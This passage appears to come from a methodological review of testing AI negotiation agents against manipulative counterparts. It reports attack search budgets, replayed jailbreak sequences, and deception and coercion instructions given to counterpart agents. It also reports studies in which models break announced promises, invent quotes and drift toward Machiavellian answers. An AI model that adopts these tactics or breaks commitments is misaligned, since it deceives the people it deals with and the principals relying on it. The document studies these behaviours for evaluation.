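| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 | 2.2 |

This gain is smaller than it looks, because the three attackers also ran three times as many battles. No two of them found exactly the same input, as expected with free text, so the combined totals are just the numbers of battles won. The number of tasks on which an agent failed at least once is more informative. With Opus 4.6 as the only attacker, Opus 4.6 itself failed on 7 tasks, GPT-5.4 on 8 and Gemini on 9. Adding the other two attackers left the first count at 7 and raised the others to 9 and 12.

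The extra attackers revealed some new weaknesses, mostly in Gemini, but Opus 4.6 might also have found them with more battles. In one of the added tasks, the agent plays a merchant in a game. Opus 4.6 won none of its five battles against Gemini on that task, but won 10 of 15 in a later experiment. To show that using different attackers helps more than running extra battles with one, a tester would have to compare three attackers with the best single attacker on three times its usual budget.

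### Replaying saved attacks

A counterpart can also skip the search by reusing an attack that someone else has found. Jain and colleagues saved the messages from 62 successful battles and sent each sequence three times to each of the three models, so the attacker could no longer adapt. The agent again started afresh for every message.

The saved sequences worked in 125 of 186 trials (67 per cent) against the model they had originally succeeded against, and in 44 of 372 trials (12 per cent) against the other two models. More than half of those 44 successes came from sequences found against GPT-5.4, which worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. Sequences found against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114 trials.

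Replaying saved attacks is an easy way to check whether a repaired agent still has an old weakness, but a poor way to compare models. An agent can look safe simply because the tester collected the attacks against a different agent. Even against the same model, the attacks failed in a third of trials, partly because the researchers had selected sequences that succeeded once, some of them by luck.

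### How much a real counterpart could spend

A supplier that trades with the company only once gets one negotiation and cannot learn from earlier refusals. Its chances may still be higher than the 0 to 1 per cent in the first row of the success table, because it could use a saved attack against the same model. Few attempts therefore don't imply little preparation. The replay experiment doesn't give this supplier's exact odds, because each trial could send several messages in separate sessions before one worked. The company also has to count attempts across all its suppliers. If 200 of them each try once, independently and with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the company faces the same 63 per cent risk as before.

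A regular trading partner can learn from past negotiations, but having a record of them does not always help. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash bargained with each other 20 times with the full history available. In most pairings, their earnings barely changed between the first five negotiations and the last five. Results improved when one side used the history to model its opponent, generated five possible moves, simulated the rest of the negotiation for each and chose the best. A test of a repeat trader should therefore give the counterpart both a memory and enough computing time to use it. It should also give the purchasing agent whatever records it would have in practice, because only the supplier can learn if the purchasing agent starts every negotiation afresh.

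A supplier that trains its agent offline can do most of its searching before the company sees any messages. If the company's purchasing agent runs on a model that anyone can rent, the supplier can rehearse against that model thousands of times, lacking only the company's private instructions. Wang and colleagues ran a small prompt search in this way. Training can help even against a model that the agent has never practised on. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to buy products, using only a Qwen seller. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, their trained buyer kept an average of 0.41 of the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget, while a GPT-5.4 buyer kept 0.18.

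For an agent built on a widely available model, the tester should assume that the supplier has already searched extensively for attacks, even if it will get only one negotiation. Restricting the search is reasonable when the model is private or the deals are too small to repay the effort. A supplier will not spend $10,000 to find an attack that gains $15 a sale unless it expects several hundred sales.

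### Success as a curve over budget

A tester can report how the success rate changes as the budget grows, instead of choosing one budget. The rounds table above is an example. The tester can calculate the rates for smaller budgets from the same runs by counting how many had succeeded by each cutoff. Opus 4.6 failed slightly more often than GPT-5.4 after ten rounds and slightly less often after 15, and a single cutoff would not show this. Neither difference is statistically reliable, but a ranking based on one cutoff could easily have reversed at the other.

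Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger reversal between two jailbreak methods tested on Vicuna-7B, another old model. One method repeatedly rewords the request and could produce up to 25 responses, while the other hides the request in a science-fiction story and could produce only one. Rewording led by 32 percentage points under these limits but trailed by 50 when both methods could produce five responses. The change also cut the rewording method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

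The curve needs a clear definition of success. Most tests count a run as successful if at least one attempt succeeds, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter count in which every attempt must succeed. If a tactic works 90 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, it will almost certainly work at least once in ten negotiations, but has only a 35 per cent chance of working in all ten. As the number of attempts grows, the first measure rises and the second falls. The tester needs the first measure for a rule such as never inventing a rival quote, because one lie breaks the commitment.

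The main objection to these curves is that a budget can't be measured on a single scale. Jain and colleagues estimate that their 945 battles used about 26,000 model calls, 110 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and 104 hours of running time, or roughly a million tokens and an hour for each success. They did not record the cost in money. An attacker with more computers could finish sooner by running many battles at once, but it could not run the rounds of one battle in parallel, because each attempt depends on the previous reply. Liu, Wang and colleagues could run their simulations in parallel, so their method used more tokens without adding much delay. Real negotiations also limit the number of attempts, since a supplier can't try again after the company has stopped dealing with it, however many tokens it has left.

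Although this objection rules out converting everything into one number, a tester can still plot success against the number of negotiations. The tester would keep the other parts of the budget fixed, state what they were, and record the calls, tokens, money and time used at each point. If one counterpart succeeds more often than another while using less of everything, it is the stronger attacker however the resources are weighted. If it uses fewer negotiations but more computing time, which is stronger depends on which of the two resources a real supplier has more of. For the purchasing agent, separate curves for a one-off trader, a repeat trader and a firm that trains offline would be more useful than an average of the three.

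## Measuring broken commitments

A tester has to decide what the counterpart must achieve in a successful run before plotting success against budget. The counterpart might get the purchasing agent to lie, to overpay, or to become more willing to deceive suppliers later. Detecting all of these takes three kinds of measure. *Conduct measures* compare what the agent does with what it said or what its instructions require. *Payoff measures* record what each party gains or loses. *Disposition measures* record how the agent's tendencies change, usually by asking it the same questions before and after the interaction.

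These measures can give different results for the same run. If the agent breaks a promise and saves the company money, a conduct measure records a failure and a payoff measure records a gain, while a questionnaire might show no change.

### Plans, announcements and actions

To calculate how often an agent breaks its word, a tester needs a record of what it said before it acted. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, get this record by splitting each round of a game into stages:

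1. Each agent privately writes a plan, including the action it intends to take and what it will announce.
2. The agents announce their intended actions one after another, and each sees the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and then privately chooses its actual action.

After each round, the agents see what everyone announced, did and earned, and rate each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings go into the prompt for the next round's plan.

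The researchers define two rates from these records:

break rate = actions that differ from the announcement / all actions

premeditation rate = breaks where the announcement also differed from the plan / all breaks

Suppose the purchasing agent tells a supplier that it will buy at $60 and then buys elsewhere. The break was premeditated if the agent's private plan was already to buy elsewhere, but not if the agent had planned to keep its word and changed its mind when a cheaper offer arrived.

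In games with more than two options, it can be unclear whether a broken commitment was premeditated. For example, an agent might plan to contribute 1 token, announce 5 and then contribute nothing. The published formula counts this as premeditated, but the researchers' explanation excludes it because the agent did not act as planned. Testers who reuse the measure have to choose one version and say which one they used.

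Shi and colleagues tested three models in six games. In the main comparison, five agents running on the same model played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this 20 times for each game, which gives 1,000 actions for each combination of model and game. The table shows the break rates, with the premeditation rates in brackets:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
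| Diner's dilemma: order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol bar: go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half go, or stay at home | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the commons: catch up to 5 fish from a lake that collapses if the total is too high | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: volunteer, or risk a large loss for those who did not if nobody does | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
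| Public goods: put up to 5 tokens into a shared pool | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest link: choose an effort level, with a reward that depends on the lowest effort | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

Each model's break rate depends heavily on the game. Llama-4-Maverick broke almost all its announcements in the bar game but only a tenth of those in the fishing game. Across all 18 combinations, the average break rate is 49 per cent, and about 79 per cent of the breaks were premeditated. Neither average is a good predictor of what a model will do in a particular game, so a developer can't claim that an agent "keeps its promises" based on one game.

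The premeditation rate is also weaker evidence of intent than its name suggests. It relies on a plan that the prompt required the model to write, and the model's actual reasons may differ. The prompt also listed the intended action and the announcement as separate items, which makes it easy to give different answers. Agents were instructed to maximise their own outcome, and the prompt set no penalty for breaking an announcement, so a false announcement could look like a legitimate move. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

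Like a raw count of defections, the break rate does not account for release conditions. For example, the games did not specify whether an announcement to volunteer still held once three other players had made the same announcement.

### Opportunities to break a promise

Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its 1,000 announcements in the weakest-link game, but it had little reason to break them. Each player's payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own effort. If all five choose the maximum effort of 5, each earns 3 × 5 − 2 × 5 = 5 points, which is what the Claude agents earned in every round. A player who drops to 4 gets 3 × 4 − 2 × 4 = 4. Because keeping the promise also earned the most points, the perfect record is weak evidence about how the model behaves when breaking a promise would earn it more.

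*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* controls for temptation by calculating it in advance. The researchers used the same six games but tested one model at a time, in a single round. They told the model what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. They covered every distinct combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five players. They asked each of nine models five times per combination and used its most common answer.

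The models broke their assigned promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29.4 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 68.2 per cent. Assigning the promises gives every model the same incentives to break them. But a model may be less likely to keep a promise that appears in its prompt than one it wrote itself, and the prompt again told it to maximise its outcome.

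A break rate of 50 per cent or more can come from an agent that ignores its announcements rather than one that often acts in bad faith. In the diner's dilemma, half of the scenarios assign a promise to order the cheap dish, so an agent that always orders the expensive one breaks 50 per cent of its promises. In the public goods game, five of the six possible announcements are promises to contribute, so an agent that never contributes breaks 5/6, or 83 per cent. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored 50 per cent in the first game and 83 per cent in the second at every group size. Their results fit an agent that plays the most profitable move regardless of what it promised.

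The researchers also classified each broken promise by its effect on the agent and on the group. For each type, they counted how often the models broke a promise in that way when the scenario made it possible:

| Type of break | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | 27.7% |
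| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better off | 19.3% |

These rates are not shares of all broken promises, so they do not add up to 100 per cent. One scenario can allow several types of break, while some games allow only one or two.

A broken promise can help everyone. For example, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish between them. The agent has announced that it will catch two, and the other two players have announced four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten fish, the lake collapses and nobody earns anything. If the agent catches one instead, the total is nine, the lake survives and all three keep their catch. A raw break rate counts this the same as taking extra fish at the others' expense. The selfish rate is the most relevant of the four for testing cooperative commitments.

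The classification is limited because it assumes that everyone else keeps their word. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing, and the others get 1 point each if at least one player volunteers. If nobody does, everyone loses 5. When several players have promised to volunteer, one who withdraws gains a point and harms nobody, so the classification counts this as a win-win break. In Shi and colleagues' first round with Llama-4-Maverick, 98 per cent of the agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did, and every agent lost 5 points. Each withdrawal would have been harmless if the others had kept their promises.

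The same approach can make tests of the purchasing agent more informative. The tester can identify the negotiations where an invented quote would have lowered the price, and report how often the agent lied in those. An agent that never lied because the supplier always opened with a fair offer has not really been tested for honesty.

### Whether the agent notices that it is breaking a promise

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* also used GPT-5.1 to score the reasoning behind 20,428 promise-breaking answers from 1 to 5 for awareness. About half got the lowest score because the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. Only 16 per cent got a 4 or 5, for openly treating the choice as a breach or the announcement as a strategic move. The share with the lowest score ranged from 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 83 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

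The prompts probably explain why this seems to conflict with the high premeditation rates. Shi and colleagues asked each agent to plan its announcement and its action together, which draws attention to any gap between them. In the one-round experiment, the announcement was text the model had not written, and the prompt asked for only brief reasoning. A short explanation that leaves out the promise is weak evidence that the model overlooked it.

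Some of the counted breaks may also be errors. In one published example, Qwen3-30B had promised to catch no fish. Its reasoning concluded that catching none was best and that a larger catch would break its promise, but the recorded choice was five fish. A tester should therefore read a sample of the transcripts before treating a break rate as a measure of dishonesty.

Neither study included a counterpart built to manipulate the others, so both sets of rates are baselines. In both, models told to maximise their payoff often abandoned their announcements without adversarial pressure, so a tester has to subtract the baseline rate before attributing broken commitments to a counterpart's manipulation.

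### A broken announcement that benefited everyone

The diner's dilemma shows how badly a break rate can mislead. Five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more points of enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, which raises each diner's share by 6 / 5 = 1.2. The diner who switches therefore gains 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 points whatever the others order, and each of the others loses 1.2. In equilibrium everyone orders the expensive dish and gets 10 − 8 = 2 points, though each would get 5 − 2 = 3 if they all ordered the cheap one.

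GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick had almost the same break rate in this game, but they earned different amounts:

| Model | Break rate | Average payoff | Usual announcement | Usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | 2.00 | Cheap | Expensive |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 98.4% | 2.99 | Expensive | Cheap |

The average payoffs show what the agents ordered. If a share *e* of the orders are expensive, the average enjoyment is 5 + 5*e* and the average cost is 2 + 6*e*, so the average payoff is 3 − *e*. GPT-5.2's average of 2.00 means every order was expensive, and Llama-4-Maverick's average of 2.99 means only about 1 per cent were. The menu has two dishes, so an agent that breaks its announcement orders the other one. GPT-5.2 therefore promised to cooperate and then defected, while Llama-4-Maverick announced it would defect and then cooperated.

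Announcing that one will order the expensive dish is not a cooperative commitment, since it takes nobody else's interests into account. Llama-4-Maverick therefore broke almost no cooperative commitments in this game, while GPT-5.2 broke a cooperative commitment in 96.7 per cent of its turns. Similarly, if the purchasing agent tells the supplier that it will not go above $60 and then pays $65, it departs from its announcement, but the supplier gains. The statement may have been a bluff that breaks a rule about honesty, but the agent has not broken a promise to cooperate. A tester can avoid counting such cases by calculating the break rate only for announcements that promise something to the other party.

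The agents' ratings of each other are also a poor substitute for measuring what they did. The Llama-4-Maverick agents gave each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5 although nearly all of them cooperated in every round. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in this game, the two models began by announcing cheap orders and placing expensive ones. By the fourth round they were announcing their expensive orders truthfully. The trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 as the announcements became accurate, although neither model had become more cooperative.

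### A kept commitment that lost money

Wang and colleagues used a provision-point game in their search for profitable counterparts. In the game, a project needs 100 points from the two players and is worth 70 to each. If each contributes 50, each gains 70 − 50 = 20. Against the optimised counterpart, GPT-OSS-120B contributed all 100 points and lost 100 − 70 = 30, while the counterpart contributed nothing and gained 70.

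If GPT-OSS-120B had committed to ensuring that the project was funded, it would have kept that commitment. Its break rate would have been zero even though the counterpart had exploited it as far as the project's cost allowed. The payoffs do show this damage.

If the agent's instructions in the same run forbade deals that leave its principal worse off, the agent kept its commitment to fund the project but broke its commitment to its principal. A single verdict of "kept" or "broken" would hide one of these results, so the tester needs to record each commitment separately and name its creditor.

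An agent can also lose heavily when no counterpart is told to exploit it. Shi and colleagues placed one Llama-4-Maverick agent among four agents running on another model in the diner's dilemma, with the Llama agent announcing first. It averaged 0.82 points when the others were GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 when they were Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which averaged 2.62. The researchers suggest that Llama-4-Maverick treated the others' announcements as commitments, while the other models treated them as cheap talk. It lost more when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

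That explanation may not cover every group. In the published averages for two Llama-4-Maverick agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the result reverses, with the Llama agents earning 4.38 points and the others 1.53. The result for a single agent therefore doesn't establish that one model reliably exploits the other, but it does show that how models read each other's messages can cause a large difference in payoffs even when nobody designed an attack.

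### When a falling break rate is not progress

Break rates often fell as the games went on, which might suggest that the agents were learning to keep their word. The public goods game shows that this can happen in two very different ways. Each player starts with 5 tokens, and the pool grows by half before the players share it equally. The average payoff is therefore 5 plus half the average contribution, so Shi and colleagues' payoff figures reveal how much the agents actually gave:

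| Model | Break rate, first round | Break rate, last round | Average contribution, first round | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 tokens | 0.1 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0 tokens | 2.1 tokens |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 tokens | 0.4 tokens |

Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 went from breaking nearly all their announcements to keeping nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 also began to contribute, so its announcements became more cooperative. GPT-5.2 contributed almost nothing throughout. It stopped breaking promises because it no longer promised to contribute, and by the end it was truthfully announcing that it would keep its tokens.

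Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern in the diner's dilemma. Its break rate fell from 100 per cent in the first round to 6 per cent in the second, then stayed between 12 and 28 per cent. Its average payoff remained at about 2.00, which means the agents kept ordering the expensive dish.

The break rate, the share of its promises that an agent breaks, can mislead when the counterpart is adversarial. A hostile supplier might wear a purchasing agent down until it no longer promises anything, and the break rate would then improve even though cooperation had collapsed. To catch this, a tester can also report how often the agent promises to cooperate. Multiplying the share of rounds with a cooperative promise by the share of those promises kept gives the share of rounds with a kept cooperative promise. If an agent promises to cooperate in 90 per cent of rounds and keeps two thirds of its promises,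 the result is 60 per cent. If it later promises in only 10 per cent of rounds and keeps every promise, its break rate falls from 33 per cent to zero, but the share of rounds with a kept promise falls to 10 per cent.

### Drift in what agents say about themselves

An agent might become more willing to deceive before it breaks any commitment. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) looks for such drift with a questionnaire. The questionnaire covers 12 traits from an Anthropic collection with 1,000 yes-or-no questions per trait. Six are prosocial, such as agreeableness and a desire to cooperate with other AIs; four are antisocial, such as Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends); and two concern attitudes to risk. A model's score for a trait is the share of its answers that match the trait, and its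 drift is the score after the game minus the score before.

Between the two questionnaires, the models played five rounds of a social dilemma in groups of three. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken (in which both players do worst if neither gives way) and stag hunt (in which mutual cooperation gives the best result, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing). In each round, each player sent one short message and then chose separately whether to cooperate with each opponent. The results come from over 3,500 games.

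The measured player always had a default prompt, which described it as a "competitive game player" and told it to follow the instructions. In the uniform condition, its two opponents had the same prompt. In the mixed condition, one opponent had a benevolent prompt that emphasized honesty and cooperation, and the other had a malicious prompt that told it to win by any means and lie if necessary.

The table gives the change in the default player's Machiavellianism score, in percentage points. The last two columns are mixed games in which the researchers added reminders before every response:

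| Model | Uniform | Mixed | Mixed, system prompt repeated | Mixed, system prompt and traits restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B became more Machiavellian in mixed games, while Qwen2.5-72B became less so and GPT-OSS-120B barely changed. The other antisocial traits followed broadly the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 also drifted in the uniform condition, where no model had a malicious prompt, so competition alone can change a model's answers. Some of the prisoner's dilemma games included a threat to shut down the lowest scorer, which may have increased the effect.

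Chang and colleagues describe the larger drift in mixed games as contagion from the malicious player. That is plausible for Llama-3.3-70B, whose score rose 30 points more than in the uniform condition. But the mixed condition also added a benevolent player, which may have reduced the drift. If so, a malicious player alone would cause more drift than the table shows. Running groups with two default players and one malicious player would separate the two players' effects.

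### Reminding an agent of its prompt or its traits

Repeating the system prompt made the antisocial drift worse in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, and reversed its direction in Qwen2.5-72B. The repeated prompt contained no cooperative instruction. It reminded the model before every response that it was a competitive game player, which could easily make it more competitive. The result is therefore not evidence that a company should avoid reminding its purchasing agent of its instructions during a negotiation. A reminder not to invent quotes might have the opposite effect, but the experiment did not test one.

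Restating the model's traits worked much better. Before each game, Chang and colleagues identified the traits on which the model scored above 85 per cent, which were mostly prosocial. They then repeated the system prompt together with statements that fit those traits, for example that it is important to treat people with kindness and respect. This removed the rise in Machiavellianism for DeepSeek-V3.2 and most of it for Llama-3.3-70B. Some antisocial drift remained, with Llama-3.3-70B's agreement that the ends justify the means still rising by 20 points, compared with 31 without a reminder.

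The researchers' measure of this success has a problem because they took the reminder statements from the same collection as the questionnaire. A model that has just read that it agrees with a set of kind statements is likely to endorse similar ones, whether or not it would behave more kindly. The result is good evidence that the reminders changed the model's answers but weak evidence that they changed its behaviour. Using a different questionnaire or counting cooperative moves would have been more convincing.

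### Whether the answers predict the moves

A questionnaire is useful for testing commitments only if its scores help to predict what the agent will do. Chang and colleagues do not report such a comparison, though they do give win rates for the two kinds of reminder:

| Model | Wins with system prompt repeated | Wins with system prompt and traits restated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34% | 41% |
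| Llama-3.3-70B | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19% | 26% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the two reminders produced almost identical questionnaire scores, but the win rate under one was half that under the other. For Llama-3.3-70B, the Machiavellianism scores differed by 41 points between the reminders, while the win rate barely changed. This suggests that a model's questionnaire answers and its moves in the game can change independently. The evidence is weak because a player's chance of winning also depends on its opponents. The malicious player won about 86 per cent of the Llama-3.3-70B games under both reminders, which left the default player little room to do better or worse.

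The researchers recorded trait scores before the game, after every move, and after the game, so they could check whether a player whose Machiavellianism score rises in one round is more likely to defect in the next. If not, changes in questionnaire scores are of little use for predicting broken commitments.

A tester can also measure drift through behaviour. The purchasing agent could negotiate with the same neutral supplier before and after a long exchange with an adversarial one, keeping its memory of that exchange. If it invents a quote in 2 per cent of the earlier negotiations and 15 per cent of the later ones, it has become 13 percentage points more likely to lie. The tester would need a control group that has an equally long exchange with an ordinary supplier, since the length of the conversation alone might have an effect. This takes more runs than a questionnaire, but the result doesn't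 depend on what the agent says about itself.

### Remembering a commitment under pressure

An agent may also break a commitment because it has lost track of it. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces the closest benchmark for this, PERSIST, which tests personal assistants. The paper uses "persona" to mean the assistant's record of its user's preferences, not the assistant's own character. The conversations involve no games and no counterpart with money at stake, so PERSIST offers only an analogy for cooperative commitments.

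Each conversation first establishes a preference, then introduces vague or passing hints that might seem to contradict it. Finally, it applies one of six kinds of pressure: appeals to authority, conformity, emotion, urgency, reciprocity or the relationship. For example, a user who has said that they avoid meat might later remark that everyone at work recommends a steakhouse. The assistant should not conclude that the user now eats meat.

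PERSIST measures how often the assistant's response still respects the established preference under pressure. It also measures drift, the probability that the assistant's internal record gives to wrong values. The researchers tested CORE, a system that decides whether to update the record, wait for clarification or ignore each new piece of evidence. Using Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, CORE preserved the preference in 80.8 per cent of cases, compared with 71.9 per cent for the strongest rival method. Its drift was 10.1 per cent, compared with 12.6.

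CORE wrongly updated its record in 20.9 per cent of the relevant cases when the pressure came before the user had expressed a clear preference, and in 11.6 per cent when it came afterwards. If the same is true of commitments, an agent may be easiest to manipulate before it has a clear record of what it owes and to whom. A tester could check this by having the supplier apply the same pressure before and after the purchasing agent makes its promise.

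Zhang and colleagues also separately score whether an assistant updates the record when a user really does change a preference, because an assistant that ignored all new evidence would otherwise look perfectly robust. The same applies to commitments that a creditor can release. An agent that keeps insisting on a purchase after the supplier has cancelled it shows no drift, but it has failed to recognise a valid release.

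A recall test for the purchasing agent could simply ask it after each negotiation which promises it had made and which rules applied. If the agent invents a quote and cannot state the rule against doing so, it may need a better record of its instructions. If it states the rule correctly, forgetting is a less likely explanation, and a reminder may not help.

Since no single measure covers all of these failures, a test report needs several of them side by side:

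| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Break rate | Actions that differ from announcements | Who benefited, valid releases, and promises the agent stopped making |
| Selfish breaks per opportunity | Breaks that benefit the agent and harm the group | Harm that arises only when several agents break their promises together |
| Premeditation rate | Breaks that the agent had already planned in writing | Intentions that the agent did not write down |
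| Gains and losses | Exploitation and bad bargaining | Broken promises that cost nobody money or benefit the principal |
| Questionnaire drift | Changes in how the agent describes itself | Whether its behaviour changed |
| Behavioural drift | Changes in how it treats a neutral counterpart | Changes that appear only with the original counterpart |
| Recall under pressure | Commitments that the agent has lost track of | Commitments that it remembers and breaks anyway |

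## Showing that the counterpart caused the failure

Suppose the purchasing agent invents a rival quote in 30 per cent of its negotiations with a hostile supplier. That figure alone doesn't show that the supplier caused any of the lies. The agent might lie just as often to an honest supplier, since models often break commitments when nobody is manipulating them. It might have misread the rule, for example by treating an old list price as a current quote. Chance also affects the figure, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same negotiation can end differently.

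The effect of the manipulation is therefore a difference between two rates:

effect = break rate with the manipulative counterpart − break rate with a baseline counterpart

If the agent also invents quotes in 10 per cent of its negotiations with an ordinary supplier, the manipulation added 20 percentage points. This figure is an average over many negotiations. It doesn't show which lies the hostile supplier caused, because nobody can observe how the same negotiation would have gone with an ordinary supplier.

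### A matched baseline

The baseline supplier has to match the hostile one in everything except the manipulation. Both should run on the same model, open at the same price, know the same facts and have the same tools. If the hostile supplier opens at $95 and the baseline supplier at $60, the comparison measures the combined effect of the opening price and the lies.

The rules and turn limits also have to be the same for both suppliers. If an agent exchanges twelve messages with one supplier and six with the other, it has twice as many opportunities to invent a quote in the longer negotiation, so it could lie more there without any manipulation.

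Finally, the tester has to repeat the runs. Suppose the agent lies in 6 of 20 negotiations with the hostile supplier and in 2 of 20 with the baseline one. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to 44, so the hostile supplier may have had no effect. With the same rates in 200 negotiations with each supplier, the interval narrows to between 12 and 28 points.

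### Two assistants arrange a meeting

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Inter-Agent Influence*, using a scheduling negotiation. Two AI assistants, each acting for a team leader, have to agree on one of eight hourly slots for a meeting. Each assistant sees only its own leader's calendar. Each leader's preferred slot clashes with one of the other's appointments, but there is always exactly one slot that suits both.

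One assistant is the agent under test, and its instructions never change. The other is the counterpart. In the baseline, it has the same instructions as the agent under test: put the leader's preferred slot forward and stick to the facts. In the other conditions, the researchers told it to win the preferred slot by persuasion without making anything up, by deception, or by coercion. For coercion, it could file a complaint about the other assistant or a bad review of that assistant's leader. Six models played the counterpart and three played the agent under test, with about 2,000 runs or more in each condition:

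| Counterpart's instruction | Counterpart's preferred slot | Slot acceptable to the counterpart | No deal | Counterpart's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.511 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.506 |
| Deception | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.782 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.544 |

The score is 1 for the preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a slot that clashes with an appointment or for no deal. The counterpart got its preferred slot far more often with persuasion than in the baseline, but so many talks ended without a deal that its average score stayed about the same. Only deception raised the average score substantially.

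Runs that end without a meeting are a poor measure of failure by the agent under test, because the counterpart held its preferred slot to the end in all 2,062 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered a compromise in 94 per cent of the persuasion runs, yet 62 per cent of them ended without a deal. It conceded the counterpart's preferred slot in only 1 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for Gemma 4 31B and 62 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. A tester who counted every run without a deal against the agent would rank the most resistant of the three models last. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less resistant to lies, and conceded the slot in 53 per cent of the deception runs.

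In this experiment, the persuasion and deception instructions also told the counterpart to hold its preferred slot unless something important changed, but the baseline instructions did not. Some of the rise from 2.7 to 36.3 per cent may therefore come from the counterpart's stubbornness rather than persuasion or deception. Another baseline, in which the counterpart holds out without trying to persuade anyone, would show how much.

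Comparing deception with persuasion avoids this problem, because both conditions included the instruction to hold out and a limit of 12 messages. Permission to lie raised the share of preferred slots by another 33.4 points and cut the share of failed talks from 34.9 to 13.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the permission to lie caused these changes.

The coercion figures are not comparable with the others. The researchers mistakenly limited those runs to 8 messages, and every coercion run without a deal stopped at that limit. Some of them might have reached a deal with four more messages. The counterpart was also instructed not to concede, suggest alternatives or argue its case, so the 53.5 per cent reflects a different style of negotiation as well as the threats.

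An assistant that gives up an hour its leader had already booked has made a bad deal, but it never promised anyone that it would protect that hour, so these results measure exploitation. To measure broken commitments with the same design, a tester could instruct the assistant never to move a particular appointment and count how often it moves it anyway under each condition.

Another experiment comes closer to that. Two AI agents acting as researchers shared a forum, and one had a hidden instruction to draw the other away from its current work. The other researcher changed direction 21.4 percentage points more often than when both worked in good faith. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the increase was more than 62 points. However, changing direction can be a sensible response to new findings, so it does not always mean that the agent abandoned its instructions. In the remaining experiments,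 where the counterpart sought another agent's approval, all three kinds of influence raised approval rates overall, and deception raised them most.

### Three estimates of one effect

A counterpart does not always follow its instructions. In the scheduling negotiation, an automated checker found a false assertion in only 67 per cent of the runs where the researchers allowed the counterpart to lie. Smith and colleagues therefore estimate the effect in three ways.

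To estimate the *effect of assigning the instruction*, the researchers compare all the runs that had the instruction with all the baseline runs, whether or not the counterpart followed the instruction. This estimate is the most trustworthy because the researchers decided which runs got the instruction, so nothing about the negotiation could have influenced the choice. It combines the counterpart's skill with its willingness, so a counterpart that lies very well but usually refuses to lie will have a small effect.

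The *effect among runs that attempted it* is measured only on runs in which the counterpart tried the assigned method without using a forbidden one. The counterpart decides when to try, so this measure can mislead even though it seems closer to the question. If a supplier makes threats mainly when the buyer is already refusing, threats will be correlated with failed talks even if they caused none of the failures.

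The *complier average* is the average effect in runs where the counterpart uses the method if instructed to and otherwise doesn't. It keeps all the runs and scales up the effect of the instruction:

complier average = effect of assigning the instruction / increase in the share of runs with an attempt

Suppose telling the supplier to invent deadlines raises the share of negotiations with an invented deadline from 0 to 60 per cent, and raises the purchasing agent's rate of lying from 5 to 17 per cent. If the invented deadlines caused the whole 12-point increase, they raised the rate of lying by 12 / 0.6 = 20 points in the negotiations where the supplier used them.

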